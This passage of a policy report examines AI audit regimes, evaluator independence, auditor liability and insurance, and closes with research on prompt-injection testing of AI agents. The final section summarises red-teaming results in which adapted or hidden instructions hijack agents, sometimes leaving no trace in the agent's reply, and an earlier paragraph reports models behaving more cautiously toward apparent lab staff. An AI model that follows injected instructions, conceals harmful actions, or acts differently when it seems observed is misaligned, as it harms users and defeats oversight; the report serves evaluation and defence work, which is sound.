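- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

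The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31 to hire an external auditor and until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for its safety controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has decided what its controls should achieve. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

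### The draft Great American AI Act

The most detailed rules for auditors are in a bill that Congress has not passed. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations".

To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests, its audit methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Center would have to revoke the licence if the firm's methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which is a stricter rule than most schemes for auditors have.

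The draft would require audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The fixed computing threshold may become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. Each developer would need its first audit within a year of the law's enactment and another every six months. The auditor could demand unredacted records, interviews and access to systems, and would have to report any significant limits on that access. If new information made an earlier finding invalid, the auditor would have seven days to tell the Center.

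Illinois requires auditors to check whether a developer complies with the law. The federal draft would also require them to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An auditor can establish that a developer tested whether its model would help someone make a weapon, but no audit qualification prepares anyone to decide whether faster software development is worth a small chance of 50 deaths.

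The timetable looks unrealistic too. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to set up the Center and another three months to appoint its director. If it used all that time, the director would have about seven months to write the regulations and license the first firms. The audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. A firm would have to recruit scarce specialists for about two years of guaranteed work, soon after auditors saw the Pentagon quickly suspend a mandate.

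| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | Draft federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary | Discussion draft |
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Six signatories | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Whether the developer's controls work | Compliance, and whether the safeguards are adequate |
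| Who may audit | An independent third party | An independent auditor or evaluator | A firm with a federal licence |
| How often | Every year | No set interval | Every six months |

None of these audits is designed for the retailer. Illinois and the federal draft focus on catastrophes, so an auditor could approve a model even if hidden instructions easily cause it to pay small, improper refunds. The draft would also exempt audit reports from freedom of information requests, so customers would find it hard to learn what the auditor found.

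### Auditors ask for rules

Audit firms have complained that the accord is vague. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, wrote in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might, for example, hire a firm that helped design its controls and limit the audit to a few minor risks. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

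Both firms have something to gain. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and rules modelled on accounting would favour it over the small research groups that test frontier models. Desai also praises the joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering, and Schellman does both audits. But she is right about the gap, and she admits that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

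On September 18, before the accord existed, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking for rules on outside evaluation. They want each developer to admit several outside organisations, which would keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also say no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.

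The condition about other business could exclude some of the largest potential suppliers of auditors. Large accounting and consulting firms have the staff to audit developers, but many also earn money by helping clients install the developers' products. PwC, for example, became a reseller of ChatGPT's business version in 2024.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have started to give evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

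METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives up any veto over METR's reports but keeps a narrow right to require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in, or depend financially on, the company they evaluate. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies announced a partnership in 2025 to sell and install Claude, so Accenture would probably fail the open letter's test.

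METR had earlier reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report on much weaker terms. Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust Anthropic not to use its veto.

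Another review by METR shows what an outsider can learn from private documents. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this claim was less certain in the private version and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private report could have made this useful correction, but Brinsa complains that the public got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence.

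In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR;
- Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models;
- Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave;
- Goodfire, a company that examines models' inner workings.

Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. These limits are understandable because a report could reveal how to steal a model or get around its safeguards. But a long delay could make a report useless to the retailer, whose supplier may have replaced the model before publication. The small size of the field also complicates independence. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received money from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, in its 2025 funding round.

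Working inside the company also has drawbacks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to have access to staff because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end the arrangement.

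Evaluators may not see a model's normal behaviour. According to Krywko, Transluce found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses a company account may still see slightly more cautious behaviour than the retailer's customers do. Some tests should therefore look like ordinary use.

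### Four levels of assurance

The term "independent audit" could describe both METR's short review of one document and months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits.

| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and their baseline for all frontier AI |
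| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, trusts fewer of the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and assesses the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access to Anthropic looks like a step from AAL-1 towards AAL-2. It is still far from AAL-4, because six people can't be sure a company of thousands has shown them every model and failed test. Customers should therefore treat even a good audit as evidence that depends on the company's cooperation, not as proof that the company hid nothing.

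Vague promises would be easier to compare if each audit report had to state its level. Under the accord, one company could commission an AAL-1 audit and another an AAL-2 audit, and both would have "hired an external auditor". Someone would need to check the stated levels, since auditors might be tempted to overstate them.

Brundage and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first is an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. A firm could qualify to test for biological risks, for example, without having to show expertise in information security, and firms could form consortia to cover expertise they lack. The second is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. This body would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke a firm's accreditation,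 and the government would approve its standards. The federal draft gives a similar job to a government agency, which would have more authority but might find it harder to recruit specialists.

Either body might hesitate to punish an audit firm when there are so few. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the world's largest companies had only four big audit firms to choose from. If METR served several developers and a regulator found serious faults in its work, revoking its accreditation could leave all those developers without an experienced evaluator.

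Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm, and make people wait before moving between developers and auditors. But they worry that barring every expert with equity in an AI company would leave too few auditors. Much of the knowledge of how to train and test these models is inside the companies that build them, which usually pay their staff partly in shares.

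Anthropic's rule seems a reasonable compromise because it applies only to shares in the company under review. A former OpenAI researcher with OpenAI shares could still evaluate Anthropic, although an unfavorable report might help OpenAI and therefore the researcher. Disclosing the shares and using a mixed team would reduce that risk. The federal draft requires independence from the whole AI industry, which could exclude many such researchers if regulators interpreted it strictly.

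The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could benefit from more demand for audits. It still openly describes the shortage of auditors and how much even the best ones can't yet verify. Its proposals also include legal safe harbours for auditors who follow good practice.

### Can the same people serve everyone?

The frontier developers don't need a large number of auditors. If each of the accord's six signatories took on a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 auditors in total. With four such teams each, they would need 144, about an eighth of the number of certified assessors in the American CMMC programme. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make the teams larger, but even then a few hundred people could probably do the work.

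Independent auditing is hard to expand because auditors have to be some of the most skilled people in the field, and developers are already using the same groups. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect both audits. Money may also limit METR's growth. It has traditionally relied on donations and not charged developers for evaluations, which protects its independence but means that more demand doesn't automatically pay for more staff.

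Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the wider market's work, so the two markets compete mainly for people who can attack AI systems and judge the results. Frontier developers can offer these people better pay and more interesting access than retailers can, so if both markets grow at once, retailers will probably have to wait for auditors.

Audits of developers could also save work for customers and their auditors. The evaluator could publish a short summary for customers of each version of a model, covering how often hidden instructions succeeded in standard tests, who can read customers' data and how much notice the developer gives before changing the model. The developer could redact details that would help an attacker. The retailer's auditor could then concentrate on the payment tool, the delivery notes and the staff who approve refunds. Illinois has until 2028 to encourage this kind of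 summary, and the accord's signatories could ask for one in the contracts they have to sign by December 31.

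## Who is liable when an audited system fails

The contracts that frontier developers have to sign with auditors by December 31 will need to specify who pays if an audit misses something, as will the online retailer's contract with the firm that checks its refund agent. Liability affects how many auditors there are and how careful they are. A small firm may refuse work if one missed prompt injection could bankrupt it, but a firm with no liability has less reason to be careful.

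An auditor could face a claim from its client, an outsider who relied on its report, or someone the audited system harmed. The client has the simplest claim because it has a contract. The client must still show that the auditor worked carelessly and that this caused the loss, since an auditor normally promises reasonable care, not a perfect result. Outsiders and injured people have no contract, so they first have to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

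### Outsiders who relied on the report

In the best-known American case, the rubber importer Fred Stern & Co. hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. in January 1924 to certify its balance sheet. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fake sales to the ledger, and the auditors apparently never looked at the 17 invoices behind the entry. Ultramares, a finance company, asked Stern for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and relied on it to lend Stern money. Nobody had told the auditors about Ultramares. Stern went bankrupt less than a year after the audit.

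In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court set aside a jury's award of $187,576.32 to Ultramares for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence, but objected that a single slip could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court therefore held that accountants were liable for honest blunders only to their clients.

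The court still let outsiders sue for negligence if the work was mainly for them. In an earlier case, for example, a bean seller asked public weighers to certify a weight and give the buyer a copy. The weight was wrong, so the buyer overpaid, and the weighers had to make up the difference. Outsiders can also sue for fraud, which in Cardozo's view includes claiming to know something one has not checked. The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. A jury could find that they had never checked, so the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

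The fraud rule could make auditors liable for claiming tests they never ran. Suppose an auditor writes that it tested the refund agent for prompt injection, but it only read the retailer's policy on the subject. Anyone who received the report and lost money by relying on it might have a claim, even in New York. An auditor who ran a reasonable set of attacks and missed one would be much less likely to be liable. The rule could also expose accountants to claims for signing pre-written SOC 2 conclusions, if anyone proves they did so.

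Britain's leading case also involved misleading accounts. Caparo already owned shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and bought more after Fidelity issued its audited accounts. It then took over the company, found its finances worse than the accounts had indicated, and sued the auditors. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as a bidder or as a shareholder buying more shares. The law required audits to help shareholders as a group supervise the directors, not to help anyone choose investments. The company itself could sue its auditors if their carelessness let a director steal from it.

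The case is also known for a three-part test of whether someone owes a duty of care. The harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. For an audit report, closeness depends largely on whether the auditor knew who would use the report and for what purpose.

American states differ on when someone other than the client can sue an auditor over a report. New York still requires a relationship with the auditor close to a contract, while many other states let a limited group sue if the auditor knew the group would receive the report and roughly how it would use it. A SOC 2 report normally names the kinds of people who may use it, such as the company's customers. This excludes casual readers but could help a customer argue that it belonged to the intended group. Before releasing a report to other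 readers, audit firms often make them sign a letter accepting that they can't sue.

A public certificate is riskier for the organisation that issues it. In 1969 a California court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval and invited the public to rely on that seal. A company that promotes a safety badge for AI agents to ordinary customers could face the same argument.

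### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Courts are usually more willing to protect people from injury than from lost money. In 1998, for example, the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to an injured passenger. The longest dispute over a certifier's duty to injured people concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

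The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, the kind of private assessor that the AI Act also uses. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved silicone gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The women could expect little from a bankrupt manufacturer, so thousands of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

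One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany, and the German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, to interpret the law on medical devices. The court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the rules, the notified body must take all necessary steps to investigate. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. It left each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation from the notified body, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Case Analysis* (2017).

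Schmitt then lost in Germany, because the courts there had found no warning signs that TÜV Rheinland should have followed up. The French courts had evidence of one: in 2004, PIP made about 20,000 implants but bought none of the approved gel. It had removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but had not falsified the records of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have noticed that the gel purchases did not match the number of implants.

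The French litigation went back and forth for a decade:

| Date | Court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court in Toulon | Liable |
| July 2, 2015 | Appeal court in Aix-en-Provence | Not at fault |
| October 10, 2018 | France's highest civil court | 2015 ruling overturned and the case sent to Paris |
| February 11, 2021 | Appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, on separate claims | Liable, with €3,000 each in provisional compensation |
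| May 20, 2021 | Appeal court in Paris | Liable for part of the period, with €3,000 to €6,000 each in provisional compensation |
| May 25, 2023 | France's highest civil court | Breach of duty in the Aix case confirmed, compensation annulled; Paris ruling partly annulled |

The 2018 ruling spared about 1,700 women from repaying compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). In the first of the 2021 rulings, the court accepted claims from 13,456 women, bringing provisional payments to about €40 million. It rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable for failures in monitoring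 PIP's quality system, but only for the period from September 1, 2006 to April 6, 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

In 2023 the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, confirmed that the certifier had breached its duty in the Aix case and upheld the liability of the French company, which had done audits as a subcontractor. But it annulled the compensation because the appeal court had contradicted itself. That court had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud started in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. The same day, the Cour de cassation annulled part of the Paris ruling in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*.

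The court in Lyon had to reconsider the remaining issues, and either side could appeal again. Thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, the courts had found the certifier at fault but had not set a final amount of compensation for the women.

TÜV Rheinland says it was also a victim. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it points out that the criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding the company, and that its job was to check procedures, not the finished implants. Both points are fair, but the fraud is a weak excuse because a certifier could have spotted it in the purchasing records.

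The refund agent's auditor could face a similar argument. Suppose the payment processor recorded 3,000 refunds in March but the agent's log shows only 2,600. An auditor who had both totals and did not ask about the 400 refunds missing from the log would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. The auditor would have a far better defence after matching every record but missing a new kind of prompt injection.

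### Trustwave and stolen card data

Security assessors have also been sued, but the results have been less encouraging for outsiders. Trustwave, one of the largest firms that check companies against the PCI DSS card-payment standard, faced at least three notable suits.

In late 2013, attackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target. In March 2014, two banks whose customers were affected, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Target and the security assessor Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems in September 2013 and found no vulnerabilities. Trustwave replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to it and that it did not monitor Target's network. Both banks dropped their claims within days, so no court decided whether an assessor owes anything to the banks that issue the cards.

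The second suit came from a client. Affinity Gaming, a casino company, hired Trustwave in 2013 to investigate a breach. Affinity alleged that Trustwave examined only a small part of its systems and wrongly claimed to have contained the attack. Another security firm, Mandiant, later found that the attackers had returned or never left. Affinity sued in Nevada in December 2015. The case does not appear to have produced a judgment on whether Trustwave's work was negligent.

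In the third, the insurers Lexington and Beazley tried to recover money from Trustwave after paying its client, Heartland Payment Systems, $30 million between them. Trustwave had assessed Heartland as compliant before attackers stole card data from it in 2008. The insurers sued in Illinois in 2018, and Trustwave asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed them nothing. This dispute does not appear to have led to a judgment that Trustwave's assessments were careless either. An insurer that sues in its client's place normally has to accept the limits in the client's contract with the assessor, and a contract claim brought ten years after the theft may be too late.

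These cases give little support to someone suing an agent auditor over leaked data. But they don't show that security assessors are safe from liability, because companies often settle to avoid a ruling.

### The refund agent leaks customer data

Suppose the retailer's refund agent passes its audit in March. In May, the supplier updates the agent's underlying model. In June, a customer discovers that a politely worded message makes the agent reveal other people's names, addresses and orders. The leak affects 40,000 customers and costs the retailer $900,000. The retailer paid the auditor $30,000, and the contract limits the auditor's liability to that fee.

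| Who might sue | Whom | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The retailer | Proving harm, especially in the United States |
| The retailer | The auditor | The scope of the audit and the $30,000 cap |
| The retailer | The model's supplier | Standard terms that exclude or limit most liability |
| A business partner that read the report | The auditor | Showing that the auditor knew it would rely on the report |
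| Customers | The auditor | No contract, no reliance on the report and no physical injury |

The customers' best target is the retailer, which collected their data and chose to use the agent. The audit does not transfer the retailer's responsibility to the auditor, though it may help the retailer show that it took reasonable care. That argument would be weaker if the retailer knew about the May update and did not retest the agent.

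The retailer's claim against the auditor depends on what caused the leak. If the March version refused such messages and the new model follows them, the auditor did nothing wrong, because its audit covered only a particular version over a particular period. If the agent could already open any customer's record in March, and the update only made it easier to trick into doing so, the retailer would have a reasonable claim, because a competent auditor should have reported that permission. The retailer would also have a claim if it had paid for a retest after each update and the auditor had skipped one.

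Even if the retailer wins, the cap reduces what it can recover from $900,000 to $30,000. Courts usually enforce caps between businesses, but New York courts will not let a company use one to escape the consequences of gross negligence, and English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms. Some contracts also set a higher cap for data breaches, which the retailer should ask for before it signs.

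The cap does not automatically apply to outsiders. Suppose a delivery company connected its systems to the retailer's after reading the audit report, and the leak also exposed its drivers' details. If the auditor had sent the delivery company the report for that purpose, the company might recover more from the auditor than the retailer could. An auditor therefore has good reason to find out who will receive its report, and to state the agent's version and the audit's end date on the first page.

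Proof may be a bigger problem than the law. To find out whether the fault existed in March, an expert would have to attack the March version of the agent, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model it ran on. The auditor should therefore keep every test message and reply. The retailer should keep the agent's instructions, its permissions and the exact name of the model. Without these records, both sides may be unable to prove whether a better test would have found the fault.

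In Europe, new product liability rules are due to apply to software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They make it easier to claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. They would not help much here, because a leak of private information is not enough by itself to support a claim, and the rules are aimed at manufacturers rather than auditors.

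### Insurers and AI exclusions

The retailer may expect its insurance to cover the rest of the $900,000, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues explain that many existing policies were written without risks on this scale in mind, and that insurers often need government approval before they can add an exclusion.

Parts of the insurance industry have moved quickly to prepare AI exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own yet. Berkley's wording for professional and directors' liability policies is especially broad, because it excludes claims arising from almost any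 use of AI.

An exclusion in the retailer's general liability policy might make little difference to the June leak. These policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and certain claims such as libel, and many already exclude data breaches. The retailer should first check whether its cyber policy covers a leak caused by its own agent, with no hacker involved. An exclusion would matter more if an agent controlled machinery or published false claims about a competitor.

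Exclusions in auditors' own professional liability insurance could reduce the supply of audits. If a policy excludes any claim connected with AI, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim over a careless audit of an AI agent, even if the auditor used no AI. A narrower exclusion might apply only when the auditor uses AI in its work. There is little public information on how many auditors have policies with either exclusion.

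An auditor can also lose cover for work it has already done, because professional policies usually cover claims that clients make during the policy year, whenever the auditor did the work. A firm could audit the refund agent in March 2026 with full cover, accept an AI exclusion when it renews in January 2027, and be uninsured when the retailer sues that summer. Large accounting firms could probably absorb a loss of $900,000. A six-person firm of attack testers might close, or avoid auditing agents that handle a lot of money or personal data.

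Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions. They also suggest that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI risks. A clear exclusion leaves a company without that cover, but the company at least knows to buy a separate policy. If the wording is vague, it may pay for insurance and then spend years arguing about a claim.

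### Insurance linked to AIUC-1

To fill this gap, AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, markets insurance of up to $50 million for agents that meet its standard. The policies are meant to cover both the company that sells an agent and the company that uses it. Goldman says they could cover, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details or a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. They could also cover the refund agent's leak.

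The $50 million is a maximum, so the retailer might receive less. It would need to check the limit for data breaches, the deductible, and whether a missed retest or an unreported change of model cancels the cover. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the condition on model changes would matter most in June. Insurance that paid only for faults in the certified version would be of little use for an agent whose model changed in May.

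Such a policy would protect the retailer or its vendor but not necessarily the auditor. After paying the retailer, the insurer could try to recover the money from the auditor, as Heartland's insurers did with Trustwave. AIUC accredits those auditors, so a lawsuit against one would also draw attention to AIUC's judgement, which adds to its conflict of interest.

Insurers also worry about many claims at once. One bad model update could cause thousands of agents to leak data in the same week, whereas a house fire in Leeds doesn't make one in Bristol more likely. If insurers sold 200 policies, each with a $50 million limit, they could in theory owe $10 billion after a single update. They can reduce this risk by limiting how many of their clients use the same model, or by capping the total they pay for one event. With a cap, the retailer would have to share that total with other clients whose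 agents failed.

Goldman reports that Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, expects the market for agent insurance to be worth $500 billion by 2030. That seems very optimistic, since companies worldwide spend only about $15 billion a year on cyber insurance. For the next few years, most agents will probably have either no specific cover or limits well below $50 million.

### A safe harbour with conditions

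Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited safe harbour for auditors of frontier AI, which would protect them from legal liability if they met certain conditions. Auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and they may face liability out of proportion to their fees. They could therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check. Victims of a failure might sue them, and so might a developer whose share price fell because of an honest report.

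The term covers two different protections. The first, for testing and reporting, would stop a company from suing an auditor or closing the auditor's account for attacking a model in good faith or publishing an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues would require the auditor to follow agreed testing rules, disclose faults responsibly and not misuse confidential information. Developers could offer much of this protection in their contracts now, without a new law. The case for it is strong because victims give up nothing and auditors can report faults more freely.

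Protection for an auditor who misses a fault is harder to justify, because liability is one of the few things that makes a cheap, careless audit expensive for the firm that sells it. The client chooses and pays the auditor, and outsiders often can't sue. If the client couldn't sue either, an auditor who copied last year's report would have little to fear except a regulator. Supporters of protection can argue that even a competent tester will miss some attacks on an agent, and that courts may judge the work too harshly once they know which attack succeeded.

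Brundage and colleagues warn of a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm within the scope of the audit. This could happen if a government gave auditors a safe harbour and also protected developers who passed an audit. A person injured by an audited system could then lose a claim against the developer because it had passed the audit, and another against the auditor because it had followed the rules. In 2025, California considered a similar protection for developers. An early version of a bill, SB 813, would have given certified AI developers a defence against some injury claims, but the bill did not pass.

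A reasonable compromise would protect an auditor from claims over an honest mistake, up to a point, if it could show that it had:

- tested the agreed version with methods that met a recognised standard;
- kept its test records and disclosed what it could not examine;
- followed up signs that something was wrong, as the EU ruling required of notified bodies;
- carried enough insurance to pay claims up to a fixed limit.

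The auditor would lose the protection if it lied, ignored an obvious warning or claimed to have run tests it had not run. The company that made or used the system would remain fully liable to the people it harmed.

The fixed limit has a precedent in accounting. German law caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in a required audit of a company's accounts at €16 million for a listed company and much less for most others. A cap like this makes the risk easier to insure and lets a small firm work out whether it can afford to take the job. For agents, the limit could rise with the amount of money or personal data an agent controls, so that a $30,000 audit of a refund agent would carry less risk than an audit of a bank's trading agent.

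The insurance condition could still reduce the number of auditors in the short run. If insurers exclude AI audits from ordinary professional policies, even skilled small testing firms may be unable to meet the condition. A government that makes audits compulsory should therefore check before the deadline that there are enough auditors and that they can buy this cover.

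## What an audit misses when the auditor lacks the skill

Legal protection for careful auditors makes sense only if courts and buyers can tell a careful test from a careless one. This is difficult with AI agents because either kind of test can produce a report that the agent resisted 900 attacks. That number means little unless the reader knows who wrote the attacks. In several experiments, the same system looked fairly safe to one set of testers and very unsafe to another.

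### Known attacks and new ones

The clearest comparison is in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that would license auditors under the draft federal act. CAISI's staff gave an agent simulated office work and attacked it with prompt injections from a public test set. The best of these succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to write new attacks for the agent's model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

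The testers developed their attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so they had not just fitted the attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking tasks. An auditor with only the public set would have reported that the agent resisted about nine attacks in ten. The agent ran on the same Claude model in both tests, so the gap came from the attacks. That model dates from October 2024, so neither figure describes a current product.

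Attackers succeed partly through persistence, and a novice auditor can repeat a test as easily as an expert can. When CAISI's staff tried five malicious tasks once each, the average success rate was 57%. It rose to 80% when they made 25 attempts at each.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of them over 90% of the time. Two of the defences change how the prompt presents the user's task. Standard attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95%. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the standard attacks succeeded in none.

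These attackers had a lot of computing power, and in some tests they could see inside the model. A thief after a $100 refund would not go to that much trouble, so the 90% success rate doesn't predict what would happen to the online retailer. It does suggest that a near-zero score on a standard test set is a poor measure of how a system would fare against a determined attacker.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on a small open model. On average, the strongest known attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adapted one 41.8%. The paper proposes a rival defence, which gave its authors a reason to test the others hard. Still, some of the defences that did best against known attacks failed up to half the time against adapted ones. A buyer who compared two agents by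 their scores on a standard test could therefore pick the worse one.

### What the public competitions found

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model eventually failed in every kind of job.

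The competitors' attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time through the chat window and 27.1% of the time when the instructions were hidden in material the agent read. An auditor who tests the refund agent only by chatting with it, as a customer would, could miss the more dangerous route.

A smaller competition followed, with 464 participants, 13 newer models and 41 scenarios. This time an attack had to do harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, so an auditor who read only the replies would have missed every successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

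A few skilled people had a disproportionately large effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack families that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single participant. The most versatile family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An audit firm that employed one of those four people would probably have found faults that a much larger team of average competitors missed.

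Testers also seem to learn little about hard targets by practicing on easy ones. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models in the competition, but attacks that worked on the weakest models hardly ever worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor who qualified by breaking an old or poorly defended agent may be unable to break a well-defended one.

The success rates probably overstate the danger from real attackers. Competitors could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. But an auditor can ask for the same access to an agent, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a good audit could find.

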